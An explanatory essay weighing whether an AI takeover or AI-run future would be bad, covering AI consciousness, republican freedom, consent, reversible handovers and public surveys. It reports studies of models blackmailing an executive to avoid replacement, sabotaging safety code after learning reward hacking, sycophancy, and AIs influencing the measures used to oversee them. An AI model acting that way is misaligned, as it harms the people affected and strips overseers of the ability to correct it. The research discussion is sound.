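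One of Barnett's critics replied that evolution worked under constraints that don't apply to AI. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain may be how it learns. Developers train a language model by adjusting it from outside, and the model never receives the reward as something it could feel. The critic thought there was about a 20% chance that something like this is right, so he wasn't ruling out AI consciousness. His argument is mainly about pleasure and pain, which hedonists care about most.

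Research in 2025 and 2026 didn't settle the matter. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model named the concept correctly about 20% of the time. This is evidence that models have some limited access to their own internal states, but it isn't evidence that those states feel like anything, and Lindsey didn't claim that it was.

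In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Shiller, Duffy and colleagues combined the evidence under many rival theories of consciousness. They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for simpler programs. The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more sceptical, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case making a computer more intelligent wouldn't bring it closer to consciousness.

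These findings concern current systems, while the opening example is set decades ahead and may involve very different ones. Their developers might also be able to choose whether to make them conscious. Someone judging that future today can reasonably give AI consciousness a substantial probability, but not one near 0 or 1.

Consciousness could also make an AI-run future worse, if the systems suffered. Suppose that the AI systems have a 40% chance of being sentient, and that, if they are, their lives are worth 100 in total if they go well and −100 if they go badly. If good lives are three times as likely as bad ones, the expected value is $0.4 \times (75 - 25) = 20$. If the odds are reversed, it is −20, which for a hedonist is worse than the zero value of systems that feel nothing.

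Competition between AI systems might favour minds driven by pain, and an AI in charge of the world might also deliberately build its workers to feel pain if that made them more useful. If it was indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason to avoid this. A commenter who broadly agreed with Barnett argued that if AI systems spent most of their time producing things, their welfare would depend less on what they consumed than on whether the work was stressful or frightening.

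Mistakes about whether AI systems are conscious could be disastrous in either direction. Fernandez and colleagues judge that the worst case is a society that wrongly believes its AI systems are not conscious, because it might inflict suffering on an unprecedented scale. They rank the opposite error second, which could lead people to give up resources and power for beings that feel nothing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. These aims can conflict, because constant surveillance and retraining might protect humans but wrong the AI systems if they are moral patients.

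### What else a successor would need

Even if AI systems were certainly conscious, the blogger Scott Alexander would want to know more before accepting them as heirs. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he imagines two futures. In one, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and make art we couldn't understand, much as a caveman couldn't understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious cloud of tiny machines turns everything into paperclips. He expects something between the two and lists the features that would make him more comfortable with it.

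Besides consciousness, Alexander wants there to be many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a language model already run, but he thinks many of them working together might be more like a hive than a nation. It is unclear why individuality should matter so much. A total utilitarian would care only about the amount of well-being in the hive. The criterion makes more sense for someone who values friendship or disagreement, since both need at least two minds.

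He also wants successors to have art, philosophy and curiosity. Some of this would come with almost any goal, because even a paperclip maximiser has to study physics. Music might not, since in humans it may be an accidental result of how the brain works, and training an AI hard for a narrow goal could eliminate such things. The hundredfold rise in discovery in the opening example therefore shows that the AI systems find knowledge useful, but not that any of them would want to know something that had no use.

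Alexander doubts that humans will keep a place in this future by merging with AI. People have never merged with their tools, even when surgeons could have joined the two, and connecting a brain to an AI would mean rewiring most of the brain. In chess, teams of a human and a computer beat computers alone for about ten years, until the human had nothing left to add. He expects any similar period for cyborgs to end before the technology to create them exists.

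### Preferring one's own kind

Even if AI systems met all these conditions, Alexander would feel some resistance to AI replacing humans. He imagines aliens, more advanced than we are and just as conscious, sending a fleet to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. If humans could defeat them with a computer virus, he thinks nearly everyone would want to use it, including people who call a preference for humans speciesist. He also doubts that anyone would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

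These examples show that people may defend themselves against an attacker of equal moral worth, but they don't show that humans matter more. The aliens' attack would be wrong even if they were human, and Alexander explains the case by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force. His argument is therefore strong against a violent takeover but has little bearing on gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over power in a series of voluntary steps.

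Someone who prefers humans needs a stronger claim to object to a peaceful handover to conscious and flourishing AI, for example that people may give extra weight to their own kind. Most people accept something like this within families. A mother who saves her own child before a stranger's isn't a bigot. She does it because of her relationship with the child, not because she thinks the child is superior. Humans similarly share a history, languages and unfinished projects, and someone who has spent a lifetime on one of these can reasonably want human heirs to continue it.

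Critics who call this reasoning speciesist say it would also excuse racism, since people of one race can share a history too. The usual answer is that partiality allows us to give extra help to those close to us, but not to seriously harm others. A parent can pay for their own child's education instead of a stranger's, but can't steal from the stranger to do it. By this standard, humans could keep the Earth for themselves and decline to create AI successors, but they couldn't create conscious AI systems and enslave them.

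If AI minds were numerous enough, their total well-being could outweigh even a strong preference for humans. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion humans or 10 trillion equally happy AI minds. Someone who adds up well-being would favour the humans only if they counted each human more than 1,000 times as much as each AI, which is far more partiality than most people would defend. But most people also treat beings who already exist differently from beings we might create, and on that view, failing to create the AI minds wouldn't wrong them.

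A total utilitarian has to reject that distinction, with awkward results. A critic pointed out that total utilitarian reasoning seems to justify the colonisation of the Americas, since modern farming supports far more people there than lived on the land before. A defender replied that killing weaker groups almost always makes things worse in practice, so a utilitarian should have a strong rule against it. This reply is sensible about human history, but it offers weaker protection against an AI that could predict the results of its actions much better than the colonists could.

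Someone can also be partial to human beings, and want them to survive and do well, without thinking that a world shaped by humans' present preferences would be the best available. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, because these include the preferences of sociopaths and sadists.

### Compared with rule by a few humans

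The comparison so far has been between an AI-run future and one run by humanity as a whole. But AI could also help a small group of humans seize power. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking this would be worse than an AI takeover, and presents *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* as a rough research note.

Davidson starts from the claim that AI systems behave better than people. Evolution favored selfishness in humans whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from it during their lives. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI throughout its training and reward it for honesty and kindness. Davidson thinks this is why the models of early 2025 were more patient and less selfish than most people, and he expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

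However, the relevant comparison is between the AIs and humans who would seize power, and these are unlikely to be average. Davidson points out that an AI seizing power is evidence that its training went wrong. We are much more uncertain about the values of future AI than about those of humans, so a seizure of power could change our estimate of an AI's values more than our estimate of a human's. Suppose that human values are normally distributed with a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that AI values are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 30, and that only agents scoring below 30 seize power.

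| | Average of all | Average of those who seize power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 50 | 26 |
| AI systems | 70 | 16 |

The AI systems are better on average, but the ones that take over are worse. Davidson argues that this kind of model is too pessimistic about AI, because willingness to seize power depends more on respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good an agent's long-term aims are. Training might give an AI decent aims without that respect. If good aims and respect were completely unrelated, the AI systems that seized power would average 70, the same as the rest. The two are presumably related, but less closely than the model assumes, and nobody knows how closely.

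Selection affects humans too. Davidson expects the kind of person who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and callous, and possibly vengeful or sadistic, but sees little reason for an AI to be cruel for its own sake. He also thinks a superhuman AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a dictator could also avoid them by following AI advice. In the dictator's favour, many cruel people are cruel because it helps them gain or keep power, and someone with total security and unlimited wealth would have less need for it. Most humans also like friendship, games and love, so even a selfish ruler might leave room for them.

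### Is present AI really kinder than people?

Davidson's premise about AI behaviour rests largely on conversations, in which models are usually patient and polite, but politeness can hide a lack of concern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. A friend who did that would be pleasant but not very kind, especially to the person being deceived. Training models on user approval might encourage this behaviour, since Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that users rated conversations with a risk of disempowerment more highly than average.

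Models behave worse when kindness conflicts with a goal. In one crisis staged by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario left the model few other ways to protect itself, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real office. Nobody ran the test on people, but it seems very unlikely that 96% of office workers would blackmail someone to keep their jobs.

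Davidson anticipated a more general problem, that future systems would be trained mostly on automated tasks such as programming, which reward success instead of kindness. He expected such systems to care about things like using resources efficiently, and thought they might waste much of the future. But he didn't expect them to be selfish unless a faulty reward signal accidentally encouraged it.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied almost exactly that accident in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage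 the work 12% of the time. Ordinary training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers also found ways to prevent most of this, including telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it didn't learn to link cheating with being bad.

This is a serious difficulty for Davidson's premise, since an AI that seized power would be acting as an agent rather than chatting. The break-ins of July 2026 also count against the premise, because the agents harmed a real company while pursuing an assigned task. These findings fit Davidson's picture of systems that care about a task and too little about anyone affected by it, though none of them shows the kind of malice he fears in a dictator.

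Learning from human writing doesn't guarantee kindness either. As a commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* points out, human kindness depends on whom people include in their group, and outsiders have often received none. A model that learned to imitate people could imitate anyone from Buddha to Stalin, depending on the conditions. Training can make the better characters more likely, but a system that took over the world would be in conditions nobody had trained it for.

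The premise is therefore reasonable for everyday conversation but doubtful for agents with something to gain. That weakens the case that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but doesn't reverse it, because the people most likely to seize power are also much worse than average. A human takeover seems more likely to bring deliberate cruelty, while an AI takeover seems more likely to bring a future with nothing of value. Even if they made the same predictions about both, someone who cares most about preventing suffering might fear a human takeover more, and someone who cares most about there being good lives in the future might fear an AI takeover more.

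## Whether losing control is bad in itself

If we judge rulers only by what they do with their power, we overlook anything that might be wrong with having a ruler nobody can remove. Suppose a benevolent AI governs so well that everyone is healthy, rich and content. People choose their own work, friends and homes, but the AI decides what society builds, studies and permits, and no person or group can overrule it. Someone who judges a future only by people's well-being would find nothing wrong with this one. Others appeal to freedom, autonomy or consent to argue that these people have lost something serious.

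### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers got control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), argues that this would be disastrous even if the AI were kind. His argument rests on Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which also lies behind Bales's idea of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts republican liberty with two older ideas distinguished by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, negative liberty (the absence of obstruction by others) and positive liberty (mastery of oneself). People ruled by a benevolent AI would have plenty of negative liberty but would lack republican liberty, because they could do as they liked only as long as the AI let them.

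For Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. Taxes in a working democracy interfere with people without dominating them, since citizens can challenge the tax and remove the government. Sparrow writes that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if they aren't convinced, they must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it if necessary. A friendly superintelligence could consult people and explain its decisions, but they still couldn't stop it.

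Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if the AI were certain never to turn against them, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI's design made it incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and isn't sure that a system with the limit would count as an agent. Morgan Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but are still agents.

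The underlying dispute is whether something that will certainly never happen can make people less free. A slave with a kind master clearly isn't free, since masters die, go bankrupt and lose their tempers. Once all such dangers are gone, the remaining objection is to the relationship itself, in which one side's position depends entirely on the other's goodwill. Some people find that dependence degrading regardless of the risk, while others don't see how it is harmful.

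Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to flatter a superintelligence, much as pets work to please their owners, and to struggle to plan while worrying about how it will react. But anyone who cares about outcomes would already count fear and flattery as bad, and the example rules them out by assuming that everyone is content. To object to that example, a republican has to say that failing the test is bad even for people who never notice that they fail it.

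Luck objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow or meet as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Many people will find that absurd, though a committed republican could accept it.

Luck then imagines that humanity, made decadent by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. An AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can act against them prevents it. He thinks the second AI is clearly better, although it dominates us. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while leaving a good ruler able to interfere for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus defends it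 because children couldn't otherwise get proper care and intimacy.

These examples show that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms, but not that domination is harmless. Luck accepts that people would be less free and isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. So they disagree partly about how much freedom is worth, and neither offers a way to measure that.

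### Autonomy

Joshua Krook, in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), also imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. As its advice becomes better than people's own judgment, they let it decide what job to do, whom to date, how to vote and what to have for dinner. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't act in their own interest. People can keep deciding for themselves and get worse results, or they can give up their autonomy, which he defines as the capacity to determine the course of their own lives, from their own motives and without external control.

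Krook assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, and he defends this assumption with the example of slavery. Slave owners in the American South tried to justify slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. In response, Krook cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy.

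This defence doesn't support the assumption. If the slaves were miserable, they had received no reward, so we can't learn from their case whether a real reward would have been enough. The relevant case is a slave who really is happy. Most people would say that this slave is wronged too, which supports the more modest claim that autonomy matters apart from happiness. Krook's stronger claim is that no reward could compensate for losing autonomy. This is implausible, because it implies that it would be wrong to accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing autonomy in return for ending all chronic pain.

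Krook's argument also has less force against the benevolent AI than it first appears, because that AI leaves private life alone. People lack only a say over the direction of civilisation, and objecting to that on grounds of autonomy means extending the idea from a person to a whole people. This is a reasonable extension, since the inhabitants of a well-run colony may want independence even if they expect worse roads, because they want to govern themselves. But a people isn't a single mind with its own motives, and someone who cares about choosing a career may not care who sets the research budget.

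Analysis and Synthesis' blog post *The AI takeover* (2025) describes two other things that people might lose under a comfortable AI government. They could no longer take pride in scientific progress, even indirectly, and over the centuries human discoveries would become "intellectual fossils". Their emotional lives might also become poorer, because courage would be play-acting in a perfectly safe world and generosity would hardly be a virtue in a world of abundance.

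Both losses seem real, but neither comes from losing control. The post itself notes that any sufficiently advanced AI would overtake human scientists, whether or not it was in charge, and a safe and rich world would give people few chances to show courage even if humans ran it.

Krook also expects people to lose skills, including critical thinking and the ability to care for each other. A benevolent AI could prevent this by making people practise, as a good teacher does by withholding the answer. But the AI would then decide how much people did for themselves.

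### Consent

Carlsmith is open to sharing power with AI only if humans choose it with full knowledge, and he objects to AI systems forcing it on them. On this view, two otherwise identical AI-run worlds could differ morally because people chose only one of them. Similarly, someone who donates a kidney and someone whose kidney is stolen may end up equally healthy, but only the second has been wronged.

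Carlsmith's concern is partly practical. He wants humanity to become mature enough to understand its options before it loses the power to choose among them, and a mature choice is more likely to be a good one. The kidney example shows the other part of his concern on its own, since stealing a kidney is wrong even if the victim would have been wise to donate it.

Real consent to AI rule would be hard to get. If 60% of people voted for it, the other 40% would be ruled by AI against their will. Elections also impose a result on the losing side, but the losers can try again at the next one. An irreversible vote should presumably require much more agreement, though it is hard to say how much. Voters would also need to understand what they were agreeing to, and a persuasive AI could convince them that they understood when they didn't. They would need a tolerable alternative as well. The employee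 who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to a handover was resigned to it, which is much weaker than consenting.

Tony Rost, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), describes how a series of free choices could produce an outcome nobody chose. Legislatures see an AI authority succeed in one area and give it another, then another. Each transfer has democratic approval, but nobody votes on the combined result. By Carlsmith's standard of full knowledge, gradual disempowerment could therefore be unchosen even if people had agreed to every step.

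### What the power to reverse is worth

The arguments from freedom, autonomy and consent would all apply even if everyone knew the AI was good. A more familiar reason for keeping control is that nobody will know this, so people need to be able to correct a mistake. This reason is instrumental, meaning that control matters for its results, and it no longer holds if people are certain that the AI is good.

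The earlier takeover example can show how much the power to reverse might be worth. The future is worth 100 if humans stay in charge, 150 under an AI with good values and 5 under an AI with bad ones. Suppose that people can also hand over control for a trial period and take it back if they think the AI has bad values. Taking it back leaves a future worth 90, because the failed trial does some damage. People notice bad values with probability $d$, and they wrongly reject an AI with good values 10% of the time. If the AI has good values with probability $p$, the power to reverse adds

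$$85\,d\,(1-p) - 6p$$

to the value of a permanent handover. The 85 is what people save by escaping an AI with bad values (90 instead of 5). The 6 is a tenth of the 60 they lose by rejecting an AI with good ones (90 instead of 150).

| Chance that the AI's values are good | Permanent handover | Reversible, people notice 80% of bad AIs | Reversible, people notice 20% of bad AIs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
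| 20% | 34 | 87 | 46 |
| 60% | 92 | 116 | 95 |
| 95% | 143 | 140 | 138 |

If the AI has a 60% chance of having good values, a permanent handover is worse than keeping control, but a reversible one is clearly better than keeping control if people are good at spotting bad values. The power to reverse can therefore be a reason to give AI more authority, since people can try an arrangement and end it if it goes badly. At 95%, the power to reverse makes things slightly worse, because the total loss from wrongly rejecting good AIs is larger than the total gain from escaping bad ones. People who took account of how rare bad AIs were would ignore apparent signs of bad values, and the power to reverse would then add nothing.

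If people notice only 20% of bad AIs, a reversible handover at 60% is worth less than keeping control. Rost gives several reasons to expect people to be bad at noticing. Legislators can supervise a central bank because they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its governors, replace them and change its mandate. All of this requires legislators to judge how well the bank is doing. The overseers of a superintelligence might see good results without being able to tell what caused them. The AI could also predict and influence the measures used to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures reflected what people cared about.

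Better tools for looking inside AI systems would help reveal hidden reasoning, but Rost thinks the deeper problem is that humans might be unable to follow that reasoning even with full access to it. People might then have every legal right to switch the AI off but not know when to do so.

They might also find that the switch works only if the AI lets it. Rost suggests that an AI might choose to accept correction, perhaps because it sees that keeping human trust helps it govern well. If it reliably did so, people would have everything promised in the table, but they would still be dominated in Pettit's sense, because their power to stop the AI would depend on its continuing to let them. This arrangement should satisfy someone who wants control only as insurance, but not a republican.

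### Who has control now?

Most people have almost no influence over civilisation today. A single voter among 100 million hardly ever decides an election, and many people live under governments they can't remove. So it can seem that most people would lose nothing under the benevolent AI.

Republican theorists reply that freedom doesn't require anyone to have decisive influence. Pettit asks for "equally shared control" over those in power, and 100 million voters can remove a government together even though each has a tiny share in the decision. This reply is good for people in democracies but much weaker for the subjects of a dictator, who would exchange a cruel ruler they can't remove for a kind one. But dictators die and their regimes can fall, so even these people would lose the chance that they or their children will one day govern themselves.

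A benevolent AI might also reduce the total amount of domination. Many people are at the mercy of a violent partner or a bullying employer, and the AI could protect all of them. Luck quotes Pettit as wondering whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he describes. Domination comes in degrees on Pettit's theory, so a republican would have to weigh domination by millions of such partners and employers against domination by one supremely powerful AI. Sparrow doesn't attempt this comparison, which is the biggest gap in his case.

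Another objection is that handing decisions to others often makes people freer. Someone who hires an accountant has more time for everything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate can normally still change the objectives, the rules and the authority they have given. People can dismiss an accountant, but they can't dismiss the benevolent AI. The objection is therefore a good argument for giving AI a lot of work, but not for giving it power that nobody can take back. The boundary may be hard to see in practice. *Analysis and Synthesis* warns that an AI that only gave advice could become the real government if people got used to accepting its recommendations without much thought.

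Consent is also a problem because people born after a handover will never have agreed to it. Nobody agrees to the constitution they are born under either, so if this made AI rule illegitimate, it would make every government illegitimate too. But later generations can amend a constitution, unlike permanent AI rule. Rost describes a theory on which rulers resemble trustees. They don't have to be chosen by the people they govern, but they must act in those people's interests, and the arrangement must remain revocable. This standard protects future people better than consent does. It also creates a problem for Carlsmith's condition, since a knowing choice might justify permanent AI rule over the people who made it, but not over their grandchildren.

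### The claims of AI systems

If AI systems are moral patients, the republican argument applies to them as well. Humans who can shut down or retrain an AI whenever they like have the same kind of power over it that Sparrow doesn't want AI to have over us. He sees "a profound tension" between AI's freedom and our own, and concludes that we should reconsider building such systems. Not building them would avoid the conflict, but it wouldn't settle what we would owe to any that already existed.

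If AI systems have just claims to political rights, as Carlsmith thinks they might, humans might have to share power with them. But those claims wouldn't justify a world in which humans have no say, just as one citizen's right to vote doesn't cancel anyone else's. Sharing power fairly would still be difficult. If every AI mind had one vote and could copy itself, AI systems could quickly outvote 8 billion humans. Giving each AI less than a full vote looks like prejudice, so a limit on copying might be fairer.

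Carlsmith also suggests that alignment could make human control easier to justify, because directing a system that already wants to behave as we would like is very different from forcing one that doesn't. A strict republican would answer that the system is still dominated, even if it is willing. Anyone who thinks it is acceptable for humans to dominate contented AI systems will find it harder to explain why it is unacceptable for a kind AI to dominate contented humans. They could reply that humans were there first and never agreed to be governed, but that argument is about consent rather than domination.

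### What the public thinks

Whether people would consent is partly an empirical question. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from 31 October to 2 November 2025. In the survey, 41% favoured giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy, 49% were against it and 10% were unsure. Smaller shares would let an AI determine people's rights (36%) or control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war (35%).

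The wording probably raised these figures. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), the policy question opened with the statement that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials and politicians. Respondents then had to say whether, "If AI continues to improve", they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving it to an AI. The wording gave them only a reason to say yes. The Heartland Institute, a think tank that sponsored the survey, called the results evidence of "an incredibly dangerous trajectory".

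Surveys about specific decisions found much less support. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten of 5,154 US adults would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. For each of these decisions, 45% to 54% didn't want AI involved at all. The July 2026 survey used a non-random online sample, weighted to match the population. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in March and April how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions". 23% answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 64% answered not much or not at all.

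International results are harder to interpret. A Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries found that 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. An earlier round with 1,052 participants found nearly 38%, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. But the project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a similar statement about local elected representatives, and it is unclear why the figures differ. Even the higher figure doesn't show that people want AI to govern. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. A patient can think their doctor makes better medical decisions than they do and still insist on the right to refuse treatment.

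In the same review, a minority of participants (28%) agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. That position is closer to accepting AI rule.

These surveys are weak evidence about whether people value control for its own sake, because many respondents may just think that current AI isn't good enough. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reports that 79% of 1,976 US adults want a human to always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But 75% said that AI isn't yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and people who object for that reason might change their minds as AI improves. Rasmussen asked people to imagine better AI, which may be another reason it found more support. Its question didn't mention whether voters could ever take the power back.

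## Judging four cases from start to finish

In all four invented AI-run futures below, output and discovery are at least a hundred times today's level. The futures differ in whether people can take power back and in several other facts that also matter in judging them.

- Case A, the unfeeling optimiser. An AI that feels nothing pursues a goal unrelated to anything people value. It takes the land and energy that people need, and humanity dies out. The AI never creates any beings that can feel.
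- Case B, the replacement. A civilisation of conscious AI systems takes the Earth by force, and the last humans die. The AI systems are very numerous and live very well.
- Case C, the guardian. An AI governs a human population about as large as today's. People live long and happy lives, but they can never overrule it.
- Case D, the revocable handover. People who understand what they are agreeing to hand over one area of government at a time. They can take any of it back without the AI's cooperation.

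The expected-value row in the table uses Greaves's definition with a 50% threshold and counts good lives equally whether humans or AI systems live them.

| | A: optimiser | B: replacement | C: guardian | D: handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-value definition | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Depends on what the guardian builds | Not a catastrophe |
| Agency-based definition | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
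| Total utilitarianism | Very bad | Very good | Depends on what the guardian builds | Probably good |
| Concern for people now alive | Very bad | Very bad | Very good | Good, but slower |
| Non-domination | Bad until the last human dies | Bad until the last human dies | Bad | Acceptable |

Counting rows is not a good way to reach an overall verdict, because the expected-value definition borrows its values from some moral view.

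### Why the verdicts differ

Case A is bad by every standard, but by the standard of non-domination it is bad only while people are alive and the AI has power over them that they can't check. Once they are dead, there is nobody left to dominate, so someone who cared only about domination would have no complaint about the lifeless world that followed. Non-domination can therefore be only part of a sensible view about the future.

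For people now alive, case B is as bad as case A, since they die in both. A total utilitarian thinks case B is far better, because it contains a vast number of good lives. The expected-value verdict agrees with the utilitarian one only because of the weight given to AI lives in that row. Suppose the human future is worth 100 and the AI civilisation 300. Someone who gives AI lives a tenth of the weight of human lives would value case B at 30, which is 70% less than the human future, and would call it a catastrophe. Case B is also a catastrophe under the agency-based definition, unless "humanity" includes our successors.

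AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece, treats the utilitarian verdict on case B as a reason to reject utilitarianism. It compares blissful AI systems to the "utility monster" of an old thought experiment, a being that gets so much pleasure from resources that a utilitarian should give it everything and leave humans with nothing. But a utilitarian doesn't have to prefer case B to every alternative. The essay itself describes a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that gives such beings 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, so the AI civilisation would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity.

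Whether humans could live on that share depends on total output. If output were a hundred times today's, 0.01% of it would be a hundredth of what people have now, and most would starve. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold for people just to keep what they have. AI Frontiers also objects that nobody can control outcomes precisely enough to guarantee the human share, and that utilitarians who had to choose would probably choose the AI systems. This is a good reason to worry about utilitarians taking risks with human survival, even if few would choose case B over the compromise.

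Concern for people now alive condemns case B as an outcome, but it can also favor taking large risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, points out that some versions of the model favor launching immediately even with a 95% chance of doom. To illustrate, someone with 40 years left to live would increase their life expectancy by accepting a 95% chance of immediate death if surviving meant living more than 800 years, because 5% of 800 is 40. Few people would take that gamble, partly because they also care about their children and the world continuing after them.

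Case C is excellent for people now alive, who get health and wealth without the danger. By the agency-based definition it is a catastrophe however happy they are, and a republican would object to a ruler nobody can remove. The other two verdicts depend on what the guardian does with the rest of the universe. Suppose the human future has a 10% chance of becoming a galactic civilisation worth 910 and a 90% chance of staying on Earth and being worth 10, so its expected value is 100. A guardian that guaranteed a very good life on Earth, worth 15, but never allowed anyone to leave would destroy 85% of that value. Its subjects would be better off than most people in a human-run future, yet its rule would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Its rule would not be an existential catastrophe if it helped people settle the galaxy.

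Case D fails none of the standards in the table, but it does better by some than by others. With a slow handover, some people now alive will die before they can benefit. A total utilitarian might worry that humans would use their veto to stop the AI from creating good lives elsewhere. The non-domination verdict also leaves out any domination of the AI systems by humans.

It may also be hard to stay in case D. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports a handover once people have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly scheming. He also wants the systems to be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, stable in their preferences and far more intelligent than humans. He thinks they should first have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as running a company. If the handover happens early, he would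 like humans to be able to reverse it through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention.

But he also thinks that a full handover would eventually require giving AI systems control of the legal system, and that one good way to do this is to give them political rights, after which they would greatly outnumber human voters. Either step could end people's ability to reverse the handover, making case D more like case C. Bentham's Bulldog might not mind, since he compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. That comparison works only if both sides want the same thing. A beginner on Carlsen's team should trust him because they both want him to win, but people want a veto over an AI partly because it may have different goals.

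### Case B in numbers

Case B stipulates that the AI systems are conscious and live well. Someone deciding whether to allow such a replacement would know neither. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Let $c$ be the probability that the AI systems are conscious, and $g$ the probability that their lives go well if they are. Their civilisation is worth 300 if they are conscious and live well, −300 if they are conscious and live badly, and 0 if they feel nothing. The human future they replace is worth 100. The expected value of the replacement, for someone who counts all lives equally, is

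$$V = c\,\big(300g - 300(1-g)\big) = 300\,c\,(2g-1)$$

| Chance that they are conscious | Lives go well: 50% | Lives go well: 75% | Lives go well: 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 30 | 54 |
| 50% | 0 | 75 | 135 |
| 80% | 0 | 120 | 216 |

A value above 100 means that the replacement is better than the human future. A value below 50 means that the replacement is an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold. A value between 50 and 100 means that it is a loss but not a catastrophe.

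The middle entry, 75, is in this range. If $g$ stays at 75%, $c$ has to rise to 67% before the replacement is better than the human future, or fall below 33% before it is a catastrophe. If $c$ stays at 50%, $g$ only has to rise to 83% or fall below 67% for the same outcomes. At these values, a change of one percentage point in $g$ moves the expected value twice as much as the same change in $c$. If good and bad lives are equally likely, the expected value is 0 however confident we are that the systems are conscious.

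Limited evidence is available to guide these credences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% chance that conscious computer systems are possible and a 73% chance that someone will create them. Neither figure estimates $c$, because conscious systems could exist without being the ones that replace us. Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that their survey probably included too many people who take the idea seriously. A broader survey of philosophers, cited in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), found less agreement, with 39% accepting or leaning towards the view that future AI could be conscious and 27% rejecting it or leaning against it.

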